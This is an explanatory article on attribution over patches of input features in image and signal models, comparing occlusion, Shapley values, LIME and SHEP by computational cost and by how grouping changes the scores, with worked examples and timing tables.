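# Attribution over patches of adjacent input features: what grouping saves and what it costs

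## What attribution over patches is

Attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Image classifiers commonly take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. A method that tests each pixel separately has to run the model about 50,000 times and leaves the user with 50,176 scores. Attribution over patches instead divides the photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gives each square one score.

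A feature is a single input position, such as a pixel, a time step in a recording or a word in a text. A patch is a group of adjacent features that share one score, and granularity is how finely an explanation divides the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, treats attribution as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from its features. The scores describe the model, so a stretch of background can score highly if the classifier relies on it, even if it is unrelated to the object in the picture.

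### Removal, occlusion and the Shapley value

The methods that matter most for patches remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes any such method by how it removes information and how it turns the resulting changes into scores.

The first choice exists because most models cannot run on an input with missing values. An image classifier needs a value at every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value. The replacement can be a fixed value such as grey, a sample from the data at large, or a sample from the values that are likely given the rest of the input. With either kind of sampling, the method averages the output over the possible samples. Fixed values and samples from the data at large are common because they are easy to compute, while sampling based on the rest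 of the input requires more complicated and error-prone estimation. None of these replacements is neutral. For example, a grey square over a dog's face hides the face but also adds a grey square, and the classifier may react to either.

Occlusion is the simplest way of turning changes into scores. Write $f(x)$ for the output on the full input and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ for the output with feature $i$ removed. The occlusion score is

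$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

A positive score means that removal lowered the output, so the feature supported the prediction.

Occlusion tests each feature only while everything else is present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share their winnings, tests it in every possible company. Start with all features removed, put them back one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The average of that change over all orders of arrival is the Shapley value of $i$. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, it is

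$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of the features, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The scores always add up to the output on the full input minus the output with everything removed. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values for model inputs.

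Sarpong and Commey use an example with two features. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, let the input be (1, 1), and let removal set a feature to 0. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so whichever feature is added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores ½, and the scores sum to the full output of 1. Occlusion scores each feature 1, because removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so its scores sum to 2. The whole output is an interaction, an effect that appears only when several features are present together.

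If the model instead outputs the maximum of the two features, either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so occlusion gives both of them 0 even though the model uses them. The Shapley values are again ½ and ½, because whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often closer to this case than to the product, since they tend to carry much the same information.

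### Groups as the unit of explanation

Both definitions also apply to groups of features, provided each group is kept or removed as a whole. Suppose the features are partitioned into groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, so that every feature belongs to exactly one group. For images, *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) defines a partition as a collection of disjoint pixel sets that together cover the picture. Occlusion then removes $G_j$ in a single step, and the Shapley formula runs over $m$ groups instead of $d$ features.

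In practice, a mask replaces the pixels inside the removed region with those from a stand-in image and leaves the rest unchanged. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which deals with classifiers for very large images, uses a coarse copy of the picture as the stand-in, where each pixel takes the average of its cell in a 16 by 16 grid. Removing a region made of whole cells therefore removes the detail but keeps each cell's average colour.

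Square patches on a regular grid are the simplest kind of group. They are easy to compute, and they suit vision transformers, image models that also cut the picture into squares before processing it. But the grid does not depend on what is in the image, a weakness that Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) point out in *MorphoSHAP*.

A superpixel is a patch of irregular shape whose pixels are close together and similar in colour. A widely used algorithm for making superpixels is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes step by step. SLIC spreads cluster centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, where distance combines three colour values with two position values. It then moves each centre to the mean of its pixels and repeats both steps. Thousands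 of pixels become a few hundred regions whose edges tend to follow the edges of objects, though a superpixel can still split one object or merge two. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) instead applies "superpixel" to plain square blocks, 4 by 4 pixels on one set of images and 32 by 32 on another, so anyone comparing results has to check which kind a paper means.

In a sequence, the equivalent of a patch is a segment, a run of consecutive time steps, characters or words. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022), for example, replaced one to four adjacent characters at a time with a special character that never occurs in the data.

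Some schemes use overlapping groups, so the groups do not form a partition. The shapes that Prabhakaran and colleagues extract from an image can be nested, and their heatmap gives each pixel the sum of the scores of all the shapes that contain it. Sliding windows also overlap. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports a map made by moving a 5 by 5 window one pixel at a time and giving each pixel the average score of the windows that covered it. The map has a value for every pixel and looks finely resolved, but each test disturbed up to 25 pixels at once.

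A heatmap with one colour per patch can also come from scoring single pixels first and then summing or averaging the scores within each patch. Grouping the scores afterwards saves no model runs. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) presents averaging over superpixels as a compromise for methods whose pixel maps are discontinuous. The resulting heatmap can look like one made by scoring whole patches, even though the numbers differ. In the product example, removing both features as one patch gives a score of 1, whereas the separate occlusion scores sum to 2.

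Reading a patch's score as the score of each pixel in it assumes that all those pixels affect the output equally. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) makes this assumption explicitly, and justifies it by arguing that pixels in one superpixel usually belong to the same object. This reason does not apply to a square patch that straddles the edge of an object.

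### Why group features at all

The obvious reason to group pixels into patches is to reduce computation. Occlusion with square patches needs one run for the intact image and one per patch, which comes to 197 runs on the 224-pixel photograph, compared with 50,177 for single pixels. Shapley values need far more computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review for pathologists, describes SHAP as tractable for regions of an image but prohibitively computation-heavy for pixels.

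The other usual reason for grouping pixels, that removing one out of 50,000 should change a prediction too little to measure, does not always hold. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, slide a window of *k* by *k* pixels over the image, fill it with sampled values, and record the change in the log-odds of the class. When they set *k* to 1 on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they were surprised to find a measurable effect, largest at a few sensitive pixels. However, they could not make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Windows of 10 by 10 pixels gave maps that were both smooth and reasonably sharp, and much larger windows blurred the result. They judged the maps by eye, on a small set of images, but a few measurable single-pixel effects are enough to refute the general claim.

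A better argument for patches is that neighbouring pixels are redundant. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the pixels in a window with values that were likely given the surrounding pixels. They note that a pixel then scores high only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A single pixel of blue sky scores low because its replacement will be nearly the same blue, so a method has to remove a large area of sky at once to measure its effect. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) makes a similar point, that patch occlusion works better than single-pixel occlusion because several pixels together form something the model can use.

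In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one image with grey squares of several sizes and found that the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. The model and the image were the same throughout, so some of what a map shows comes from the size of the square, though the large squares may also have revealed what the model relies on.

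### From grey squares to an explicit trade-off

Patches entered the field as a way to test whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible.

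*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which brought superpixels into attribution. LIME first cuts the image into superpixels. It then makes many altered copies, greying out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the model on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels were present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the superpixels' scores. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that the published code defaults to 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still describes image LIME as segmentation, perturbation and a fitted model, and examines what happens when the segmentation suits the image badly. Ribeiro and colleagues recognized from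 the start that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

By 2019 it was common to note that patches save computation. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) mentions that treating rectangles as features takes fewer model runs, and that superpixels are more efficient still. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) stated the tradeoff explicitly: patches reduce the number of features but make the attribution coarser. They diagnose machine faults from vibration signals, where one sample can contain several thousand values. Their reversible "patch transform" for one- and two-dimensional inputs groups adjacent points before attribution and separates them again before the model runs, so existing SHAP software works unchanged.

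Chen and colleagues present patch-wise attribution as their own proposal, although the grey-square method was already twelve years old. They argue that grouping features into patches of *k* reduces the number of subsets from $2^d$ to $2^{d/k}$, an exponential gain for a linear loss of detail. This is true of exact enumeration, but their experiments estimate SHAP by sampling the orders in which features are added, where computation falls only in proportion to the number of features.

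Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the unit deserves as much thought as the attribution method, because changing the units changes the players in the Shapley game and therefore the explanation.

### Faithfulness and readability

Whether a patch size is good depends on two goals that can conflict. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model relies on, and readability is how easily a person can understand the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues listed them as separate requirements. They argued for readability because, if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand the prediction by inspecting the weights.

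The extremes show how these goals conflict. If the whole photograph is one patch, its score is exactly the difference between the output on the photograph and the output on the stand-in. That score is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered. Scores for all 50,176 pixels might locate the evidence precisely, but few people could interpret them. Between these extremes, a score can be correct for its patch and still mislead. If a square with a high score contains the tip of a dog's ear and a lot of grass, a reader may wrongly conclude that the model is responding to the grass.

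An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call a convincing explanation plausible, and warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. This matters for patches because a tidy map centred on the main subject looks right to most people whether or not the model works that way. Faithfulness is difficult to check because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess it through proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

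## How much computation grouping saves

A removal-based method runs the model on many altered copies of the input, so its total computation is roughly the number of copies times the computation for one run. Grouping changes the number of copies. With $d$ features and $k$ features per patch, there are $m = d/k$ patches, and the saving depends on how fast the number of copies grows with $m$.

### Run counts by method

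Occlusion on a grid needs $m + 1$ runs, so patches of $k$ features reduce the number of runs almost exactly $k$-fold. In an image, $k$ is the area of the patch, so doubling the side of a square patch divides the number of patches by four. The 224-pixel photograph has 196 patches with 16-pixel squares and 49 with 32-pixel squares.

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of patches, so grouping cuts the number of outputs needed from $2^d$ to $2^m$. No other method saves as much, but exact calculation is usually still infeasible, since 196 patches have about $10^{59}$ subsets. Software therefore reserves it for very small problems. An older version of SHAP's Python library chooses it automatically for up to 10 independent features, and the R function *permshap* does so for up to 8. Limiting the photograph to 10 patches would mean using something like a 3 by 3 grid of squares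 75 pixels wide.

For larger problems the usual choice is permutation sampling, which averages over a few random orders of adding the patches instead of all of them. According to the documentation of SHAP's permutation explainer, one pass goes through an order forwards and then backwards, which takes $2(m+1)$ evaluations. If the stand-ins come from the data, each evaluation averages the output over $n$ background samples. With $r$ passes, the total number of runs is

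$$2rn(m+1).$$

An implementation from the Apache Software Foundation uses nearly the same product and multiplies it by the number of inputs to explain. The number of runs is proportional to the number of patches, $m$, so halving the patches halves the runs.

A single pass, forwards and then backwards through the features, is exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features at a time. In the earlier product example, it covers both possible orders and gives exactly ½ to each feature. Further passes matter only for interactions among three or more features. R-bloggers' *Permutation SHAP versus Kernel SHAP* (2023) notes that, for a fixed number of passes, estimates become less precise as the number of features grows. Grouping reduces the number of features, so it can reduce the error as well as the computation.

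Regression methods such as LIME behave differently because the user sets the number of altered copies. LIME's default of 1,000 copies stays at 1,000 whether the image has 50 superpixels or 500. Fewer superpixels make the estimates better instead. A thousand copies cannot determine 50,176 separate coefficients without extra assumptions, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit them equally well. When there are fewer patches than copies, ordinary regression theory gives a rough guide. If the method keeps each patch with probability ½ and weights all $T$ copies equally, the sampling variance of each coefficient is about

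$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{T - m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the output that the linear model leaves unexplained. With 1,000 copies and the same $\sigma^2$, going from 500 patches to 50 roughly halves the variance. Larger patches also tend to have larger scores, so the same amount of noise matters less. This noise is visible in practice: Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that LIME's maps often change when only the random seed does.

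Two regression packages for R, *shapr* and *kernelshap*, keep sampling until the estimated error falls below a threshold. Using fewer groups lowers the error, so these packages may stop after fewer runs.

The table below applies these formulas to the 224-pixel photograph with one fixed stand-in. The permutation column uses ten passes, the default in SHAP's older interface. The regression column uses 2,048 samples plus two per feature, the default in the explanation toolkit TrustyAI.

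| Patch side (pixels) | Patches | Occlusion | Permutation sampling | Regression | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,176 | 50,177 | 1,003,540 | 102,400 | about 10^15,104 |
| 8 | 784 | 785 | 15,700 | 3,616 | about 10^236 |
| 16 | 196 | 197 | 3,940 | 2,440 | about 10^59 |
| 32 | 49 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,146 | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| 56 | 16 | 17 | 340 | 2,080 | 65,536 |

Enlarging square patches from 16 to 32 pixels a side cuts the number of model runs by a factor of about four for occlusion and permutation sampling, but by only 12% for regression. It cuts the runs for exact enumeration by a factor of more than $10^{44}$, but the remaining runs would still take nearly 18,000 years at a thousand a second.

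### Sliding patches and stride

These counts assume that the patches tile the image without overlapping. Many occlusion maps come from a patch that slides across the image in small steps, and then the length of the step, called the stride, largely determines the cost. For a square patch of side $p$ and a stride of $s$ on an image of side $L$, the number of positions is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{L-p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2,$$

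if the patch always stays inside the image.

Bansal and colleagues used 224-pixel images, a stride of 3 and patches with sides of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. The 29-pixel patch has 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 in total. There are 5,476 positions for the 5-pixel patch and 3,364 for the 53-pixel patch. The largest patch covers 112 times the area of the smallest but needs only 39% fewer runs.

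Changing the stride has a much larger effect. Moving the 29-pixel patch one pixel at a time takes 38,416 runs. Moving it by its full width takes 49, but leaves a 21-pixel-wide strip uncovered along two edges. Covering that strip brings the total to 64. Enlarging a sliding patch without changing the stride therefore makes the test coarser while still requiring nearly as many runs.

### Why gradient methods save almost nothing

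Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change for a tiny change in each feature, without removing any features. They use backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, using each layer's derivatives to calculate those of the layer before. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 50,176 pixels, so the model doesn't have to run once per pixel.

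Some gradient methods need more than one pass, but the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Bansal and colleagues tested it with 50 to 800 copies. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the original. With 50 images, either method needs 50 forward and backward passes, whether the user wants scores for 50,176 pixels or 196 patches.

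Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service may not have. Chen and colleagues also excluded these methods from their machine-fault experiments, arguing that transforming the signal before explaining it can disrupt the gradients. In such cases, users have to use removal methods and run the model as many times as those methods require.

### Measured savings in machine-fault diagnosis

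Chen and colleagues report a rare set of timings for one model across five patch sizes. The model classifies vibration signals of 2,000 readings each, which the researchers simulated so that they knew the fault components. To explain its predictions in terms of frequencies, or of frequencies at particular moments, they transformed each signal, applied patches to the result, and reversed the transform before each run of the model. The transform can increase the computation needed, because the time-frequency version has 5,330 values, more than twice as many as the original signal.

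Alongside patches they introduced a cheaper score called SHEP (SHapley Estimated Explanation). SHEP keeps only the two extreme cases in the Shapley formula, where all the other patches are present or none are. With $P$ for the set of all patches and $v$ as in that formula, the score of patch $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(P) - v(P \setminus \{i\})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

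The first term is occlusion. The second starts with everything removed and adds back only the patch. Chen and colleagues argue that the first term captures evidence present in the signal, while the second captures the absence of evidence for other faults, which can also support a prediction.

SHEP gives the correct ½ and ½ for both earlier two-feature examples, the product and the maximum. With three features, it can be wrong. If the output is 1 only when all three patches are present, each patch has a Shapley value of ⅓, but SHEP gives each ½, so the scores sum to 1½ instead of 1. A single permutation pass gives ½, 0 and ½, which sum correctly to 1 but give no credit to the patch in the middle of the permutation.

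SHEP needs $2(m+1)$ evaluations for $m$ patches, the same number as a single permutation pass. It uses one for each patch removed, one for each patch added, and two shared by all patches. Chen and colleagues describe it as reducing SHAP's complexity from exponential to linear, but they are comparing it with exact enumeration. Their experiments ran SHAP with five permutations, so SHEP should be about five times as fast. With the smallest patches, it was 5.3 times as fast in the frequency domain and 4.8 times as fast in the time-frequency domain.

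The table shows the time in seconds to explain one signal. Each patch count includes one unit for the phase information needed to rebuild the signal.

| Patch level | Frequency patches | SHEP | SHAP | Time-frequency patches | SHEP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 335 | 11.55 | 61.26 | 1,067 | 162.48 | 783.90 |
| 2 | 168 | 3.45 | 18.21 | 534 | 61.57 | 308.25 |
| 3 | 84 | 1.58 | 17.71 | 274 | 19.79 | 98.72 |
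| 4 | 43 | 0.74 | 17.81 | 148 | 9.27 | 65.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.38 | 18.17 | 78 | 3.64 | 46.91 |

In the time-frequency domain, the number of patches fell about 14-fold from level 1 to level 5. SHAP's time fell 17-fold, from 13 minutes to 47 seconds, and SHEP's fell 45-fold. SHEP's time fell by more than its number of runs, so each run must also have become faster. One plausible reason is that the software has to reassemble the signal from its patches before every run, which takes less time when there are fewer patches.

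The choice of stand-in affected running time about as much as the patch size did. Simple masking, which replaces each patch once without averaging, took 5.04 seconds at level 1, about a thirtieth of SHEP's time. This matches the formulas, because SHEP has two terms per patch and averaged each over 15 background samples.

Chen and colleagues conclude that real-time explanation is feasible. Their simulated signals last 0.2 seconds, and SHEP's fastest time in any domain was 0.23 seconds, with 12 patches. That is fast enough to explain an occasional alarm, but on their hardware it is slightly too slow to explain every signal as it arrives.

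### The plateau at 18 seconds

The table's column for SHAP in the frequency domain does not fit the formula. SHAP took about 18 seconds at every level from 2 to 5, although the number of patches fell from 168 to 22. Five passes over 22 patches should have taken about 2 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe their timings as consistent with the theoretical complexities and don't discuss the plateau.

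Comparing SHAP's running time with SHEP's gives an estimate of how many evaluations SHAP used, because SHEP's number is known. At level 2, SHAP took 5.3 times as long as SHEP, which implies about 1,800 evaluations. At level 5 it took 48 times as long, which implies about 2,200, although five passes would need only 230. The time-frequency results at levels 4 and 5 also imply roughly 2,000. The software seems to have always used at least about 2,000 evaluations, running extra passes when five needed fewer.

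The documentation makes this plausible but doesn't confirm it. SHAP lists a `max_evals` setting for the permutation explainer. If the software always uses a fixed number of evaluations, fewer patches mean more passes in the same time. But the default is 500, according to Tessl's *Model Explainers*, a third-party summary, and that is too low to produce the plateau. Neither document mentions a minimum of 2,000, so it is only a guess that the experiment's settings included a minimum.

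Whatever its cause, the plateau exaggerates SHEP's advantage with large patches. The 48-fold difference at level 5 would be about fivefold if SHAP had made only five passes. The extra passes also made the SHAP estimates more precise at coarse levels, which matters because Chen and colleagues judge SHEP's scores against them. Users of such software may save no time with larger patches unless they also lower the evaluation budget.

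### Does an exponential saving outweigh a linear loss?

Chen and colleagues' argument that the exponential gain outweighs the linear loss of detail applies only to exact enumeration. Even there, their own timings show that the gain has a practical effect only over a narrow range of patch counts. At the speed of SHEP's runs, enumerating every subset of the 12 patches in the study's smallest case would take about 36 seconds, only twice as long as permutation sampling took. Enumeration would take about ten hours for 22 patches and more than 2,000 years for 43 frequency patches. Above a few dozen patches, it would take too long to attempt even with the exponential saving.

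With permutation sampling or occlusion, grouping features into patches of $k$ reduces both the number of runs and the level of detail by a factor of $k$. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much detail the user needs. The usefulness of an explanation does not decline steadily as $k$ grows. In the simulation, two fault components remained distinguishable at level 3 but merged at level 5, so the loss of usefulness depended on how far apart they were.

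Each further increase in patch size also saves far fewer runs. For occlusion on the 224-pixel photograph, replacing single pixels with squares of 4 by 4 removes 47,040 of the 50,177 runs, or 94%. Going from 4-pixel to 8-pixel squares removes another 2,352, and going from 16 to 32 removes only 147. On a model that handles 100 images a second, that last step saves about a second and a half and makes the area of each patch four times as large.

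## How grouping changes the scores mathematically

Grouping pixels into patches changes the scores as well as the number of model runs. The change in scores is easiest to understand if we split the model's output into interaction terms, because each way of scoring a patch is then a rule for distributing those terms.

### The output as a sum of interaction terms

As before, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present. For each set $T$ of features, let $m(T)$ be the part of the output that appears only when the whole of $T$ is present. (A plain $m$ still means the number of patches.) The definition builds up from smaller sets:

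$$m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} m(R).$$

For the empty set, this is the output with everything removed. For a single feature, it is the change that the feature makes on its own. For a pair, it is whatever the two features add beyond their separate effects:

$$m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

Rearranging the definition gives $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$, so the output is the sum of all the terms whose features are present.

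Game theorists call $m(T)$ the Harsanyi dividend. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists the properties that make it a natural unit. For example, if a function rises by $c$ only when every feature in $T$ is present, then $m(T) = c$ and all the function's other dividends are zero. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) applies the idea to image patches, treating the output for an animal as the sum of patterns such as the head, torso and tail, each made of several patches.

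An interaction term can be positive or negative. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) uses latitude and longitude as an example of a positive interaction, since together they fix a position that neither gives alone. A negative interaction indicates redundancy. The two features carry some of the same information, so adding their separate effects counts it twice.

The terms also depend on the stand-in. For the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), a stand-in of 0 leaves only one nonzero term, $m(\{1,2\}) = 1$. With a stand-in of ½, the output with everything removed is ¼, and each feature alone and the pair each add another ¼. Changing only the stand-in therefore reduces the interaction between the two features from 1 to ¼.

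With $d$ features there are $2^d$ terms, far too many to compute for a photograph. But they are useful for proofs, because we can use them to see what a score contains without calculating it.

### Three scores for the same patch

Suppose someone adds the features in a random order. The term $m(T)$ enters the output when the last member of $T$ arrives. Every member is equally likely to be last, so each feature's Shapley value includes an equal share, $m(T)/|T|$. Adding up the Shapley values of all the features in a patch $G$ gives the summed score:

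$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \sum_{T} m(T)\,\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}.$$

The patch receives a share of each term in proportion to how many of the term's features it contains.

Now suppose that patches arrive whole. The term $m(T)$ enters when the last patch containing any of its features arrives. Let $g(T)$ be the number of patches that $T$ touches. Each of them is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value of the patch as a single player is

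$$\Phi_G = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \varnothing} \frac{m(T)}{g(T)}.$$

Occlusion, which removes only this patch, destroys every term that touches it:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus G) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \varnothing} m(T).$$

All three scores treat a term that lies entirely inside $G$ in the same way, giving the patch the full $m(T)$. They can differ only through interactions that cross patch borders. For the summed score and the patch Shapley value, the difference is

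$$\Phi_G - \sum_{i \in G}\phi_i = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \varnothing} m(T)\left[\frac{1}{g(T)} - \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\right].$$

The bracket is also zero for a crossing interaction whose features are spread evenly over the patches it touches. When two features on either side of a border interact, for example, both methods give each patch half of the interaction. The methods can differ only when at least three features interact and are divided unevenly among the patches. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) finds that two-way interactions also cancel for a related measure of importance, and proposes using the remaining difference to quantify higher-order interactions between groups. A large difference is good evidence of such interactions, but a difference of zero doesn't rule them out, because they may be evenly spread or cancel each other.

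Occlusion is more sensitive to patch borders. It counts an interaction that crosses a border in full for every patch the interaction touches, so the sum of all patches' occlusion scores includes that interaction $g(T)$ times. Merging patches can lower $g(T)$ but never raise it, so each term's count either moves closer to one or stays the same.

A patch's Shapley value depends on how the rest of the image is divided. Splitting a patch on the left of a photograph can change the Shapley value of an untouched patch on the right if the two take part in the same interaction. The right-hand patch's occlusion score and summed score would both stay the same.

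LIME fits the same scheme approximately. Lin and colleagues note that if LIME weights all altered copies equally, its coefficients become Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. In their calculations for 10 to 25 features, LIME's default weights for images gave nearly the same result. A patch's Banzhaf value includes $m(T)$ only for subsets that contain all the other patches $T$ touches, so each patch that $T$ touches receives $m(T)/2^{g(T)-1}$. If an interaction involves ten patches, each receives 1/512 of it, and together they receive only about 2%. With larger patches, the same interaction may touch only two, and each then receives about half of it.

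### Crossing, cancellation and redundancy in small examples

In the table below, every feature is 1 and the stand-in is 0. Where there are two patches, their scores appear in the same order.

| Model | Patches | Summed score | Patch Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | {1, 2}, {3} | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $5x_1 - 5x_2$ | {1}, {2} | 5, −5 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| $5x_1 - 5x_2$ | {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
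| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | {1}, {2} | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product of three features has one nonzero term, $m(\{1,2,3\}) = 1$, which includes features from both patches. The summed score gives the first patch ⅔ because it holds two of the three features. The patch Shapley value splits the term equally between the two patches, regardless of how many features each holds. Occlusion gives each patch 1 because removing either one makes the output 0.

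Grouping can hide everything a model does, even when the model has no interactions. In the model $5x_1 - 5x_2$, one feature supports the prediction and the other opposes it equally strongly, so a patch that contains both scores 0. A user could easily conclude that the model ignores the patch. The only way to correct this is to divide the patch. A better scoring rule wouldn't help, because as long as the method keeps or removes both features together, this model gives exactly the same outputs as one that ignores them.

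Redundancy has the opposite effect. In the earlier maximum example, the model "$x_1$ or $x_2$", occluding one feature at a time missed both. The model's terms are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. Removing both features as one patch takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion detects the evidence. Patches can do the same for redundant evidence in an image, but only if one patch contains every copy of it.

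Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "outdoors" if it detects any one of 100 sky pixels, and a patch border leaves 99 of them on one side and one on the other. The summed scores are 0.99 and 0.01. The patch Shapley values are ½ and ½, because whichever patch is added first is enough to produce the label. Both occlusion scores are 0, because the label stays the same when either patch is removed. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The summed scores show where the sky pixels are, the patch Shapley values show that either patch is sufficient, and the occlusion scores show that neither is necessary.

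### Scoring patches directly or adding up pixel scores

*groupShapley* (2021) calls the summed score "post-grouped Shapley" and argues that there is no reason to prefer it, because it takes longer to compute and isn't a proper Shapley value for groups. The first objection is sound for removal methods. The second is weaker, because the summed score does come from a proper Shapley calculation, with features instead of groups as the players. The sky example shows that the summed score keeps information about where the evidence is, which the patch Shapley value loses.

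In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) make a more substantial case for scoring groups directly. Using credit scoring, where several features often describe the same thing, they show that summing the scores of individual features can give unreasonable results for the group as a whole.

One of their examples concerns how a lender records late payments. It might count payments under three months late and payments over three months late, or it might count all late payments and those over three months late. Both records contain the same information. Consider a client with 40 payments over three months late, none under three months late, and a high value on a third feature. Either the late payments or the third feature alone would push the predicted risk close to 1. With separate counts, the count of payments under three months late is 0 and gets no credit, so the other count shares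 the credit equally with the third feature, and the summed score for late payments is about ½. With a total and a subtotal, both late-payment features are 40 and all three features are interchangeable, so each gets ⅓ and the summed score for late payments is ⅔. Scoring the two late-payment features as one player gives ½ either way.

Their other examples involve a client whose situation gets worse. The model is

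$$f = \sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the stand-in is 0. Raising $x_1$ can only raise the predicted risk. Yet when $x_1$ goes from 2 to 4, with the other features at 2, the summed score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ falls from about 4/3 to about 7/6. The reason is an interaction across the border of the group. At the lower value, $x_3$ can cancel the effect of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is absent, and this gives $x_3$ a negative score of about −⅓. At the higher value it no longer can, so its score moves closer to zero. The total stays at about 1, so the rest has to fall. The score of the group as a single player stays at about 1.

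The problem also occurred with a model trained on a public credit dataset. When Chen, Chen and Ye changed one client's record so that a payment 30 days late became 60 days late, the summed score for late payments fell. The score did not fall when they used the Owen value, which scores groups as players before dividing each group's score among its members.

Some of this carries over to images. The patch Shapley value stays the same under any reversible recoding of the pixels within a patch, such as a different colour system or a patch average plus deviations from it, provided the stand-in is recoded the same way. Summed pixel scores can change under such a recoding. Patch values can change too if the recoding mixes pixels from different patches, as a frequency transform of the whole image does.

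The argument about worsening risk applies less well to images. A lender knows that another late payment should never lower a client's risk, but nobody knows in advance whether a brighter pixel should make an image more likely to show a dog. Chen, Chen and Ye recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic, and concede that the usual axioms may be enough for computer vision. A square on a regular grid may contain half an ear and some grass, so their principles give no particular reason to treat its pixels as a group.

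Summing still makes sense when feature scores already exist or groups overlap. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity. They summed gene scores within known biological pathways, then rescaled the sums because one gene can belong to several pathways. Treating the pathways as separate players would not work directly, since removing one would also remove parts of others. Their highest-scoring pathways included several that earlier research had linked to the diseases. This makes the scores plausible but doesn't test whether summing was better than scoring pathways as units.

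### When no set of feature scores can fit the model

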